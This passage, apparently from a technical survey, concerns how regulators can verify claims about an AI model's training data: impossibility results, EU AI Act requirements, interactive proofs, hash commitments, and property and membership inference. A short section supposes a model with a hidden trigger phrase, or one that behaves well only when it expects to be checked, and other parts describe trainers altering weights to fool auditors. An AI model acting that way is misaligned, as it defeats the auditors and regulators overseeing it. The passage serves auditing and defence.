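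5. Completeness requires this probability to be at least 2/3, because the claim is true in world A. Soundness requires it to be at most 1/3, because the claim is false in world B. No number satisfies both conditions.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the same result, because the distance between what the verifier sees in the two worlds is zero however long the conversation lasts.

Unpredictable questions don't help the verifier, because the cheating prover can answer them by running the honest program on false data. Cryptography doesn't help by itself either, because the prover doesn't need to forge a signature or break a code to do this. Comparing the data with a known reference only gives the prover something to imitate.

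In *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, Herman and Rothblum (2025) imagine a firm that collects a large set of samples and sells conclusions about it. They remark that a customer with no access to the distribution cannot verify those conclusions. In the rest of the paper, they assume the customer has some samples of its own.

To get around this argument, a verifier has to make the second or third step false. The second step fails if information about the true distribution reaches the verifier some other way, such as through the verifier's own draws, an inspector who copies the company's disks, or an employee who discloses it. The third fails if an honest prover's messages would contain something that a cheating prover cannot produce. For example, hospitals could digitally sign every record they supply. This would prevent the company from inventing patients, but the signatures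 would not reveal whether the company trained on additional records.

The threat of punishment does not solve the problem either, unless there is some chance of discovery. Choi and colleagues assume a "covert adversary", meaning a prover that lies only if it expects to get away with it. If the verifier accepts equally often whether or not the prover lies, the test does not deter such a prover.

### Hidden data and dishonest trainers

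The impossibility argument needs both a verifier with no access of its own to the distribution and a prover who may lie. If the company is honest, it can count the women in its 100,000 records and report 20%, which is more accurate than any estimate from a sample. If the company may lie but the regulator can draw from the distribution without its help, the regulator can ignore the company and run an ordinary test.

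*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives two objections to having the company hand over its training data. The data may be too sensitive or valuable to reveal, and a malicious company can manipulate what it hands over. Even with a complete dataset, the regulator would still need to verify the company's claim that it trained this model on that dataset and nothing else.

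An honest report can also be wrong. A company that collects text from the web may not know that 1% of it is text the company promised to exclude. Soundness covers this case too, because it requires the verifier to reject false claims regardless of why the prover makes them.

### Three meanings of "training distribution"

People use "training distribution" for three different things, so the verifier needs to know which one the claim is about before choosing a method.

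| Meaning | Example of a claim | How to check it with full access |
|---|---|---|
| The population that the data came from | The records are a random sample of the country's emergency patients | Examine how the company collected the records, and compare them with fresh draws from the population |
| The finite dataset | Half of the records describe women | Count the records |
| The ordered stream of records that updated the model | No update used a text about exploiting software | Repeat the training, or inspect a trustworthy log of it |

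Like the counterfeit list of Gaussian numbers, any finite list of exact measurements from a continuous population is at total variation distance 1 from that population. So a claim that a dataset "follows" a population cannot mean that this distance is small. It may mean that certain averages agree, which a tester can check, or that someone drew the records independently from the population. The second claim is about how the records were produced. The records can provide evidence against it but cannot establish it, because many sources could have produced the same list.

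The stream can differ just as much from the dataset. Suppose the company's training program goes through the undeclared 1% of records five times and the rest once. The undeclared records make up 5/(99 + 5), or 4.8%, of the updates. Or suppose half the records in the dataset are of women, but the program skips three quarters of them. Women's share of the updates is then 20%, although anyone who counts the records in the dataset will find 50%.

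The order of the training data also matters. Choi and colleagues treat the data as a sequence and describe attacks in which a dishonest trainer reorders or fabricates examples to push the model towards weights chosen in advance.

### The European Union's requirement

The EU's AI Act already contains a requirement of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the datasets used to develop high-risk AI systems must be "sufficiently representative" and have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, those concerning the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The Act's high-risk uses include triaging emergency patients.

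Taken literally, the requirement concerns datasets, and anyone who holds a dataset can compute its statistical properties exactly. Whether the dataset is representative also depends on the population the system will serve, which may differ from the one the data came from. Article 10 separately requires providers to manage how they collect data and to address its origin. It does not mention how often or in what order the training program uses each record, so the company whose program skips most of the women's records could still point to a balanced dataset.

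Article 10 also sets no distance ε or error probability, so a regulator would have to choose both before running any of the classical tests. Duddu and colleagues cite the draft version of this requirement as a motivation for their work, and note that the rules do not specify technical means of verifying compliance.

Under the Act, providers must give authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where relevant and necessary for their tasks, remotely if appropriate, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. Authorities can then see the data, but it still comes from the provider they are investigating. The source code might show how the provider selected records for training, but it is harder to obtain. An authority must show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and it must first have exhausted the checks based on the provider's data and documentation,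 or found them insufficient.

None of these duties on datasets applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I.

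The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office can order inspections and fine companies for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Inspections are especially useful here because they can provide evidence beyond what the company chose to share.

### Checking the outputs instead

One objection is that nobody needs to verify the training distribution, because what matters to a hospital is whether the model ranks patients well. The hospital can check this by having a doctor review randomly chosen rankings. If the doctor finds mistakes in 3% of 1,000 rankings, then probably 3% of the others are wrong too, give or take about one percentage point. This holds whatever data the company used to train the model, even if it was web text that contained no hospital records.

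The reply to this objection is that random checking applies the usual argument from independent samples to different data. Choosing rankings at random divides the patients into a checked group and an unchecked group that come from the same distribution, so the error rate in the checked group estimates the error rate in the unchecked group. Machine-learning researchers rely on the same reasoning when they measure a model's accuracy on examples held out of training.

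The two positions mostly agree. Training a model on patients like those it will see makes it more likely to perform well, but measuring its performance requires only that the checked patients resemble the unchecked ones. Neither position guarantees more than an average error rate.

They differ on how a checker should decide whether an answer is right. Proponents of random checking would sometimes let a person accept an answer because the model's justification is convincing, without working out the correct answer independently. This would let people check answers that are too hard or expensive to work out from scratch. But it assumes that convincing justifications are usually correct, which might not be true if the model has learned to persuade people.

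Random checks also require access to inputs, even if not to the training data. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study a verifier who wants to confirm a claimed average score with the help of the model's owner. They prove that the verifier needs on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs to distinguish averages that differ by g, however much it communicates with the owner, as long as the average is not close to 0 or 1. For g = 0.02, that is about 2,500 patients, ignoring constants. With the owner's help, the verifier needs to score only about 1/g inputs itself, or 50 patients.

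If a program generates the inputs from random numbers that both parties can see and choose, the verifier needs to generate only about 1/g of them. But the result measures the model's performance on artificial patients, which is rarely what anyone wants to know.

Couteau and colleagues assume that the verifier collects the inputs after training ends and that the owner does not change the model afterwards. Otherwise, the owner could adjust the model to the test.

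### Failures that random checks miss

An average is a poor measure of rare failures. If a doctor reviews 1,000 random rankings and finds no dangerous mistakes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that ranks a million patients a day could still make nearly 3,000 of them daily. If the true rate is one in a million, the doctor has a 99.9% chance of finding none in 1,000 checks, and the hospital would need about 3 million checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

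Some failures have no steady rate to estimate. A model might behave well until a particular phrase appears in a patient's notes. If nobody uses the phrase during the checks, the measured failure rate is zero, but that rate can't be used to predict how the model will behave once someone does. A model could also behave well only on the answers someone will check, if it could predict which ones those are.

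The training data can help with such failures. If the company's 100,000 undeclared records taught the model to react to the phrase, an auditor who read them could find the phrase and test it directly. Choi and colleagues similarly argue for verifying training data because a developer can hide a model's capabilities from auditors who only question it, and because auditors who know the training data can choose better questions.

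### Commitments and substitutes for access

Many verification methods use a commitment, a short value that fixes a set of data so that nobody can change it later without detection. It is usually the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of, for example, 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same one. A company can publish the hash of its dataset without revealing the data. If it later shows a regulator a different dataset, its hash will not match the published one.

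*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes to stop a trainer from later claiming to have used different data. According to the paper, the procedure guarantees only that the trainer used the data provided, which may contain an attack.

If the company publishes a hash of its list of records before the regulator picks record numbers at random, it cannot choose records to suit the request. But the hash alone doesn't show that the list is complete. The company with 10 million training records can commit to only the 9.9 million it declared, and the hash will still match and every record the regulator picks will be genuine. To learn that records are missing, the regulator needs evidence that depends on the data the company actually used.

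Researchers have studied three substitutes for sample access to the training distribution.

- The verifier draws some samples of its own and gets help from a prover who has drawn many more. Herman and Rothblum's protocol works this way, and its soundness assumes that the prover cannot find two files with the same hash. The verifier must be able to reach the distribution. A regulator can survey a country's emergency patients, for example, but cannot draw from a company's private dataset without the company's help.
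- The verifier examines the trained model, because different training data leave different traces in its weights. Duddu and colleagues train a classifier to judge from the first layer of a model's weights whether the training data had a required property, such as a certain proportion of women.
- The trainer keeps a record of the training run, and the verifier checks whether it fits the final model. The record that Choi and colleagues propose contains the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way, so that the verifier can repeat selected stretches of training. A cheating trainer would have to produce a false record that leads to the real weights. But a check that costs much less than the original training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few records.

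## Checking a claimed distribution with few samples and an untrusted prover

A regulator who can survey emergency patients needs little help to check a simple claim about them. If the company says that half of the country's emergency patients are women, the regulator can test this by interviewing 400 patients, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

Claims about the whole shape of a distribution take far more samples to test. Suppose each patient is described by 20 yes/no questions, which gives k of about a million possible types. The company claims that the population is at distance 0.3 from the uniform distribution over these types, a measure of how strongly patients cluster in a few of them. To check this figure to within a gap ρ of 0.1, a regulator working alone needs a tolerant test, which takes on the order of k/(ρ² log k) samples, or about 7 million patients. With the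 company's help, the regulator needs about √k/ρ² samples, or 100,000 patients, and doesn't have to trust the company. Both figures omit constants, and the second may also omit logarithmic factors.

### Sending the whole distribution

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began the study of proofs in which the verifier draws its own samples and an untrusted prover knows the whole distribution. The paper's basic protocol has a single message.

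1. The prover sends a list of the probabilities of all k values, rounded to a fixed precision.
2. The verifier calculates whether the listed distribution is within ε/2 of the claimed property. This takes no samples.
3. The verifier runs an identity test, with distance ε/3, to compare its own samples with the list. This takes about √k/ε² samples.
4. The verifier accepts if both checks succeed.

If the true distribution is ε-far from the property, any list that passes step 2 is at least ε/2 from the true distribution, so the identity test probably rejects it. The prover never sees the samples, so it cannot fit the list to them. Rounding makes even an honest prover's list slightly wrong, but the test still works because any tester that uses n samples can be made to tolerate a distance of about 1/n by using a constant factor more samples.

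The message has about k log(k/ε) bits. For a million types and ε = 0.1, that is 23 million bits, or 3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. With 40 questions per patient, there are about a trillion types and the message grows to 5 terabytes. The verifier must read all of it.

Some claims can be checked with far fewer samples. If the company says that at most 500,000 of the million types ever occur, it can list them, and the regulator can interview 30 patients and reject the claim if any patient's type is missing from the list. If the population is 0.1-far from the claim, any such list misses at least 10% of patients, so the chance that it includes the types of all 30 is at most about 4%. Without a prover, checking the same claim takes on the order of k/log k samples, or 72,000, because the regulator has no list that a single patient could refute.

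A very short message cannot reduce the number of samples this much. Chiesa and Gur proved that the length of the message in bits, multiplied by the number of samples, must be at least on the order of the number of samples a tester needs without a prover. They turn any one-message proof into a test without a prover. The tester draws one set of samples, tries every possible message on it, and accepts if any message works. A message of p bits has 2^p possible values, so the tester needs about p times as many samples to make each trial reliable enough that no false message succeeds by luck.

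### Hiding which samples are real

The same limit applies to interactive protocols in which the verifier sends only random bits and keeps no secrets from the prover, but a verifier that keeps secrets can do much better.

In one of Chiesa and Gur's examples, the values are the numbers from 1 to k, and the prover claims that no two neighbouring numbers both occur. The verifier draws ten samples, adds 1 to each with probability 1/2 and asks the prover for the original numbers. If the claim is true, a number and its predecessor cannot both occur, so the prover always knows the answer. If the source instead produces all k numbers equally often, the prover has to guess, and it gets all ten right with probability about 1/1,024. A tester without a prover needs about √k samples, up to logarithmic factors. The verifier must keep its coin tosses secret, since a prover who knew them could undo every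 shift.

In *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, Herman and Rothblum (2023) applied this idea to every label-invariant property, meaning one that stays the same when the values are renamed. The number of distinct values that occur, the entropy and the distance from uniform are all label-invariant, but the share of women is not. When no single value is very common, the protocol works as follows.

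1. The verifier makes a list. For each entry, it tosses a coin and writes down either a real sample or a value chosen uniformly from all k. It sends the list but not the coin tosses.
2. The prover labels each entry with its approximate probability, or with "never occurs".
3. The verifier rejects if a real sample has the label "never occurs". It then checks the uniform entries. If values of probability p account for a share v of the real samples, there should be about v/p such values, so they should make up a share v/(pk) of the uniform entries.
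4. The verifier draws a fresh sample and counts how often it repeats the real entries with each label. An entry with the label p should recur at rate p.

For example, the company claims that 500,000 types occur, each with probability two in a million. Actually, 500,000 types have probability one in a million and 166,667 others have probability three in a million. Each group of types accounts for half of the patients, so a real sample has an average probability of two in a million, and the false label passes step 4. It fails step 3 because two thirds of the uniform entries fall on types that occur, but the claim implies that only half should.

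To hide the excess, the company would have to label many of those entries "never occurs". But an entry of a one-in-a-million type is equally likely to be a real sample or a uniform value, so each false label has a 1/2 chance of being caught. The chance that ten false labels all go undetected is 1/1,024.

The same reasoning applies to other lies. Among the real samples with a given label, step 3 checks the average of 1/p and step 4 checks the average of p. Both averages can match the label only if all of those samples have the same probability.

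The protocol takes two messages. The number of samples and the amount of communication both grow as √k times logarithmic factors and some power of 1/ρ. The two researchers' 2022 version required similar resources from the verifier, but an honest prover needed more than polynomial time. In the 2023 version, the prover's work is roughly proportional to k.

### Committing to a distribution with a hash tree

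Many claims depend on the labels, such as the claim that a distribution is monotone. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) covers every property that a circuit of limited depth can decide from the full list of probabilities. The verifier asks the prover about a large table that encodes the distribution, and mixes in questions whose answers it can later check against its own samples, without the prover knowing which ones these are. The number of samples grows as k^(18/19), or about 480,000 for a million values, before multiplying by a factor that depends on ρ.

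In 2025, Herman and Rothblum reduced this to about √k/ρ² by having the prover commit to the whole distribution. The prover arranges the k probabilities as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node above the leaves holds the sum of its two children's probabilities and a hash of their contents. The root, which should have probability 1, is short enough to send.

Suppose the model answers "yes", "no" and "unsure" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a fourth value is unused. The tree has 0.8 above the first pair of leaves, 0.2 above the second pair and 1 at the root. To reveal the probability of "no", the prover sends the nodes on the path from the root to that leaf, and their neighbours. If the prover gives 0.4 instead of 0.3, the sum above the first pair becomes 0.9, and neither the sums nor the hashes match the root.

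The verifier picks the hash function and receives the root before it shows the prover its samples and asks for their probabilities, because a prover who saw the samples earlier could fit a false distribution to them. The verifier can also sample from the committed distribution by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and asking the prover for the first value whose cumulative probability reaches that number. Because it can both look up probabilities and draw samples, the verifier can run an identity test without reading the full list.

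The verifier must still check that the claimed distribution has the property. To allow this, the prover supplies a probabilistically checkable proof, a format that spreads any error so widely that reading a few places probably reveals it. The protocol takes four messages.

It works for any property if a computer can approximate a fully listed distribution's distance from that property in time polynomial in k. It is sound only against cheating provers limited to polynomial time, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find two trees with the same root. The other methods below are sound against any cheating prover.

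| Method | Verifier's samples for k = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1 | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant test, no prover | 7,000,000 | Distance from uniform |
| Full list, 2017 | 100,000 | Any |
| Hidden real samples, 2023 | 1,000 times a power of 1/ρ | Label-invariant |
| Hidden questions, 2024 | 480,000 times a power of 1/ρ | Decidable by circuits of limited depth |
| Hash tree, 2025 | 100,000 | Approximable in polynomial time |

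The hash tree saves communication only on large domains. With a million values, a path has 20 levels. At 40 bytes per level, 100,000 full paths take 80 megabytes, while the complete list takes 3 megabytes. For ρ = 0.1, the two methods send the same amount of data at around a billion values. With a trillion values, the paths take about 160 gigabytes and the list takes 5 terabytes.

### Why the verifier still needs √k samples

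Any protocol, including these, needs at least about √k samples to check a claim such as "the population is uniform". Only one distribution satisfies that claim, so the verifier already knows everything an honest prover would know and could simulate the prover itself. If the distribution is uniform, the verifier would accept. If it is ε-far from uniform, the verifier would reject, because soundness holds against every prover, including a simulated one. This simulation is an ordinary uniformity test, so Paninski's bound of √k/ε² applies. With the constant from that bound, a million values and ε = 0.1 require at least about 15,000 samples.

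The limit also applies to claims that at least a given large number of types occur. A uniform distribution on all million types and one on an unknown half of them cannot be told apart until samples repeat. The limit did not apply to the claim that *at most* 500,000 types occur because the company could list the types.

A prover can take over sampling from the verifier, but together they still need at least as many samples as a tester, because they could pool their samples and act as one. For properties such as entropy, an honest prover therefore needs at least about k/log k samples of its own.

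### Comparing two values at a time

A verifier can avoid the √k limit by using conditional samples, which Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2012) studied in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*. In *Interactive Proofs for Distribution Testing with Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues let the verifier draw ordinary samples and also restrict a draw to two values. If one value is three times as likely as the other, it has a 75% chance of being drawn, so the verifier can estimate the ratio of their probabilities by repeating the query.

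Checking ratios between probabilities is not enough, because the ratios stay correct if the prover multiplies every probability by the same factor. For example, a uniform distribution on 1,000 values and one on 100,000 values both give a ratio of 1 for every pair that occurs. The verifier therefore also needs to establish the actual probability of a few values, which Biswas and colleagues do by checking how many values occur.

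Suppose the company claims that 100,000 of the million types occur, when only 1,000 do. The regulator sends it 50 random types and asks it to name one that occurs. If the claim were true, about five of the 50 would occur, so the company could almost certainly name one. With only 1,000 types occurring, there is a 95% chance that none of the 50 do. If the company names one anyway, the regulator can catch the false answer by comparing that type with one it has sampled.

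To catch the opposite lie, where the company claims 1,000 types when there are 100,000, the regulator hides one real sample among 50 random types and asks the company to find it. If there were only 1,000 types, the company could nearly always do so. With 100,000, about five of the random types also occur in the distribution, so the company picks the real sample only about 20% of the time.

With such checks, the verifier can test any label-invariant property with a number of samples and queries that grows only as a power of log k, though the communication grows with √k. Without a prover, some of these properties need at least about k^(1/3) pairwise queries. For a million values, k^(1/3) is 100 and the cube of log k is about 2,600, so the prover helps mainly on much larger domains. The regulator would also need a source that can supply a random patient from either of two exact types, which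 a national registry might be able to do but a street survey could not.

### Claims that need only a few samples

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, object that a dataset buyer can rarely collect √k samples from the same distribution. They also point out that a buyer seldom wants proof that data are uniform. The seller is more likely to claim that the data have interesting clusters, and so are far from uniform. The number of samples a verifier needs to check that claim does not depend on k.

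The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a real sample or a value chosen uniformly from the k possible values, then asks which it was. If the distribution is at distance 0.3 from uniform, an honest prover answers "real" when the value's probability is above 1/k, and is right 65% of the time. At distance 0.1, no prover can be right more than 55% of the time. About 260 rounds are enough to tell the two cases apart with a 5% chance of error in each, whether k is a thousand or a trillion. Without a prover, the verifier needs a number of samples that grows as k/log k.

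Good guesses are evidence that the distributions differ, because a prover can guess well only if they do. But the protocol can't show that the distributions match, since a prover can guess badly on purpose. A regulator who wants to know whether data match a national reference therefore needs a method that takes more samples.

A variant of the protocol is zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns essentially nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The verifier combines several samples into each question, which pushes the distance close to 1 when the claim is true. An honest prover then almost always names the coin toss correctly, and the verifier already knew the result. Combining samples this way requires the smaller distance to be below the square of the larger one, as with 0.08 and 0.3, and the zero-knowledge guarantee assumes that the verifier follows the protocol. By contrast, the protocols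 for label-invariant properties reveal how many values have each approximate probability, information that a seller may want to charge for.

Canonne and colleagues extend the guessing game to two sellers who each know only their own data and claim that their datasets differ. The buyer again needs only a constant number of samples from each dataset.

### Protecting the verifier's samples

The verifier's data may also need to stay private. In the hash tree protocol, the regulator tells the company the type of every patient it surveyed. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) requires that adding or removing one person from the verifier's sample barely changes the probability of any conversation with the prover. A privacy parameter limits the change, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

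The first version of the paper, from April 2026, included a private form of the hash tree protocol. The authors withdrew it in a November revision because every request for a value's probability reveals that the verifier has sampled that value.

The revised paper proves that under strong privacy, secret coin tosses no longer help in protocols with one question and one answer. With 100,000 samples, the result holds for privacy parameters below roughly 0.003. If the verifier's message hardly depends on any one person, a different sample from the same population would probably have produced the same message. The prover could then work out a likely message, so the verifier may as well send only random bits.

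Du and colleagues give such a protocol for label-invariant properties. It needs about k^(2/3) samples when the privacy parameter is 1, and more when that parameter is smaller. Ignoring each protocol's dependence on ρ, that is 10,000 samples for a million types, compared with 1,000 for the protocol that hides real samples among uniform ones.

### Checking that a model is near the best in its class

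A hospital may care more about whether a model suits the population than about the population's distribution. Measuring the model's error rate takes only about 1/ε² fresh labelled examples, but an error rate of 15% could be excellent for a difficult task or poor for an easy one. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, therefore proposed PAC verification, named after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning. The prover must convince the verifier that a model's error rate is within ε of the lowest in some class of rules.

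If some rule in the class makes no errors, the verifier only needs to measure the model's own error rate. Otherwise, it must also find the best rule's error rate, which is the demanding part of learning.

Mutreja and Shafer (2026) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. The proof takes d points on which the class can produce every pattern of labels and compares two cases. In the first, the labels are fair coin tosses, so no rule can beat an error rate of 1/2. In the second, one label is more likely at each point, but the verifier doesn't know which, and the best rule has an error rate of 1/2 − ε. The verifier can detect this bias only when points repeat, as in Paninski's pairs. A prover cannot help, because a dishonest prover in the second case can behave like an honest prover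 in the first.

Mutreja and Shafer nearly reach this limit for rules that output "yes" on a union of d intervals. The prover divides the line into about d/ε pieces of equal probability and sends a summary of the labels in each. The verifier runs an identity test on the summary, then calculates the best rule from it. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the verifier needs about 32,000 examples. The lower bound is 10,000, and learning the rule without a prover would take a million. The honest prover's bound, however, is about a trillion examples. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for some other classes, verification takes almost as many samples as learning if the verifier may accept only rules from the class.

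A model can also be judged against a particular training algorithm. Many popular algorithms are not guaranteed to find a nearly optimal rule, so Mutreja and Shafer define a version in which the model must do about as well as the algorithm would on average.

Competition between provers can reduce the verifier's work much further. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a verifier who must choose the better of two models with help from two provers, one of whom is honest, though the verifier does not know which. Only inputs on which the models disagree can make their error rates differ, so the provers help the verifier draw such inputs at random. The verifier then asks both provers for the correct answers. Any answer they agree on must be right, since one of them is honest. If they disagree, the verifier looks up the correct answer for that input, which exposes the liar,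 and relies on the other prover from then on.

The verifier looks up only one correct answer, and the model it chooses has an error rate at most 1 + ε times the better model's. The method would suit a dispute between a company and a well-informed rival, but it fails if both provers lie in the same way.

### From the population to the trained model

A verified claim about a population does not show that a model was trained on that population. Suppose the company uses the regulator's 100,000 interviews to prove that it has described the country's patients accurately. It could send the regulator the same messages whether it trained its model on similar patients, on records that are 80% male, or on text from the web.

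PAC verification checks the model, and a model that is close to the best in its class passes regardless of the data that produced it. Goldwasser and colleagues chose this guarantee partly because a proof that a company ran its training program correctly would not reveal skewed data. Their method can detect skewed data that raise the model's average error rate, but it cannot show which records the company used.

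The protocols can also test claims about a dataset if the verifier can draw random records from it. Herman and Rothblum use this to check, with about √N/ε² draws, that a model has nearly the lowest error rate in its class on a dataset of N labelled examples. Canonne and colleagues suggest that a seller could commit to its data in advance and then reveal a few records as trusted samples. Even then, the company could have trained its model on a different dataset.

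## Inferring the training distribution from the trained model

The trained model is more direct evidence of the training data than a description of the population, because its weights depend on the records the company used. Suppose the regulator receives the model but not the data, and the company claims that half of the patients in the data are women.

### What training removes

Training is a procedure applied to data, so by the data processing inequality it cannot make two training distributions easier to tell apart. It usually makes them harder to distinguish. For example, if a company fits a straight line to patients' ages and waiting times by least squares, the line depends only on the averages of age, waiting time, age squared, and age times waiting time. Every dataset with the same four averages gives the same line, so the line reveals nothing about the patients beyond these averages.

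A neural network retains much more than that, but one record still changes it very little. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the change in OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer has published the training data and their order. They repeated a late stage of its training, which covers 50 billion tokens, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They then compared the result with the developer's model, which had otherwise been trained on the same data. Training on a document once raised the probability the model gave to each of the document's tokens by about 2.2% on average. Reordering the same training data typically changed that probability by about 0.75%.

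Different datasets can therefore produce nearly the same model, and a single dataset produces slightly different models from run to run.

### Reading a proportion from the weights

A proportion that affects many records leaves a larger trace in the model, and property inference uses that trace to estimate the proportion. Property inference began as a privacy attack, and Duddu and colleagues adapted it for verifiers.

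1. The verifier collects its own records from the population that the company's data came from.
2. For each possible share of women, it draws many training sets with that share and trains a "shadow model" on each.
3. It trains a classifier to judge, from a shadow model's first layer of weights, whether the training set had the claimed share.
4. It applies the classifier to the company's model.

Duddu and colleagues tried this on three kinds of model. The first estimates age from X-rays of hands, and the property is the share of female patients. The second predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the properties are the shares of women and of white people. The third predicts the subject of a computer science paper from a citation network, and the property is the network's mean node degree, the average number of citation links per paper.

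Recognising an exact value was often too hard, so the test usually counts a claim as true if the real value is within one step of it. A step is 10 percentage points, or one link for the citation network. A company's claim of 50% women therefore counts as true if the real share is anywhere from 40% to 60%. The table gives some results for the final version of the classifier. Random guessing, without using the model, would score 5% in both columns.

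| Property | Claimed value | True claims accepted, when the test accepts 5% of false ones | False claims rejected, when the test rejects 5% of true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female patients, X-rays | 20% | 97% | 97% |
| Female patients, X-rays | 50% | 43% | 59% |
| Women, census | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Women, census | 50% | 14% | 18% |
| White people, census | 50% | 12% | 13% |
| Links per paper | 11 | 20% | 83% |
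| Links per paper | 17 | 100% | 100% |

The test works best for claims at the ends of the range, where all the false values lie on one side and most are far away. In the middle, false values are close by on both sides. Accepting neighbouring values helped with the X-rays and citations, but not reliably with the census records. The published rates combine all the false values, so they don't show how quickly the errors fall as the true value moves away from the claim.

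For the census models, the test is nearly useless for checking the claim that half of the people are women. It also would not catch the company that omits 1% of its records from its declaration, since 1% is a tenth of a step.

### The verifier needs similar data

Property inference doesn't require the verifier to see the company's data, but it assumes that the verifier can sample from the same population. In the experiments, both parties' records came from the same source. A regulator would need many patient records like the company's, and would have to train its shadow models much as the company trained its own model. If the regulator's patients were older than the company's, the classifier might mistake the effect of age for a difference in the share of women. The shadow models also cover only the possibilities that the regulator thought of. If none of them were trained on texts about software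 flaws, the classifier has no example of how such texts affect the weights.

The method also requires training many shadow models. Training 1,000 of them took 50 minutes to about three hours on one graphics processor, but these were very small networks, and nobody could train 1,000 copies of a large language model for an audit.

### A trainer who alters the weights

A dishonest company can change the weights that the classifier takes as input. Duddu and colleagues tested an attack in which the company trains an imitation of the classifier and looks for small changes to its model's first layer that would make the imitation accept. The company then freezes that layer and retrains the others to restore the model's accuracy. The attack succeeded every time on the citation network.

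Duddu and colleagues responded by training the classifier on altered models as well. The attack's success rate fell to zero on the citation network, but it was still as high as 25% for some claims about the X-rays and 35% for some about the census records. These figures cover one method of attack, and a company could look for another.

### Falling back on secure computation

When the classifier is not reliable enough, the company can prove its claim with secure computation, which calculates a result from data that no single party can read. The company splits each number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers run by independent firms. Suppose it records a woman as 1 and a man as 0, and all sums keep only their last two digits. For the records 1, 0 and 1, it could split the first into 37 and 64, the second into 81 and 19, and the third into 5 and 96. The first server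 adds its shares to get 23, and the second gets 79. Adding these totals gives 02, the number of women. Neither server's own shares reveal anything about the records.

The company cannot act as one of the servers in this lightweight version of the protocol, because it could reverse a "no" by changing its share of the answer. The verifier has to trust the two firms to follow the protocol and not collude.

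To tie these records to the company's model, the servers also train a model on the shares, and the verifier compares the two models. For the X-ray and census models, this step took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of communication, compared with 0.01 gigabytes for checking the proportion.

Duddu and colleagues therefore use the classifier first, in one of two ways. In the first, the classifier accepts 5% of false claims, and a company that it rejects can ask for secure computation. By the rates in the table, 3% of honest companies would need this for the claim of 20% in the X-ray data, but 86% would need it for the claim of half in the census data. This protects honest companies but doesn't catch cheats whom the classifier accepts. In the second, the classifier rejects 5% of true claims, and the verifier uses secure computation to spot-check some of the companies it accepted. More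 spot checks catch more cheats but require more computation.

### Proportions in a language model's text

A proportion in a language model's training data can also be estimated from the text the model generates. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, studied models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. One method has the model generate many such conversations and counts how many of the patients are women. The other uses shadow models to learn how word frequencies vary with the share of women in the training data.

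Further training can change the result. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), the same group rewards a model for describing women, or men, until the share in its text reaches a chosen target. They propose this to keep a dataset's properties confidential. A company could use the same procedure to make data with 30% women look balanced.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that querying a released model cannot verify that its training satisfied differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training.

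### Testing for particular records

A regulator worried about texts on software flaws can ask the narrower question of whether the company trained its model on a given text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, called this membership inference. They trained a classifier to distinguish a model's predictions on its training examples from its predictions on other examples.

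For language models, the simplest test flags a text as training data if the model gives it an unusually high probability. But some texts are predictable to any model, so a better test compares that probability with the one from a reference model that was not trained on the text.

Banaei and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how well such tests work. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and predictability, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. Their main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document once. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of the documents left out, no test without a reference model caught more than 1.6% of the inserted ones. Their main test, with the twin as the reference, caught 3.8%.

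Training on a document has a real effect, but the effect varies too much between documents for a test to identify reliably which ones were in the training data. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. On average it gained 2.2% more per token, with a standard deviation of 3.1%. As a result, many documents outside the training data scored higher than documents in it. If 1% of the suspected documents were in the training data, only about 4% of the documents the test flagged would be in it.

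Detection is easier with a separate threshold for each kind of text, and when the model has seen a text repeatedly. With separate thresholds, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. For papers that the model saw one, two, four and eight times, the detection rates were 6%, 14%, 41% and 79%, although each of the last three rates is based on only about 100 pairs.

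### Testing for a whole collection

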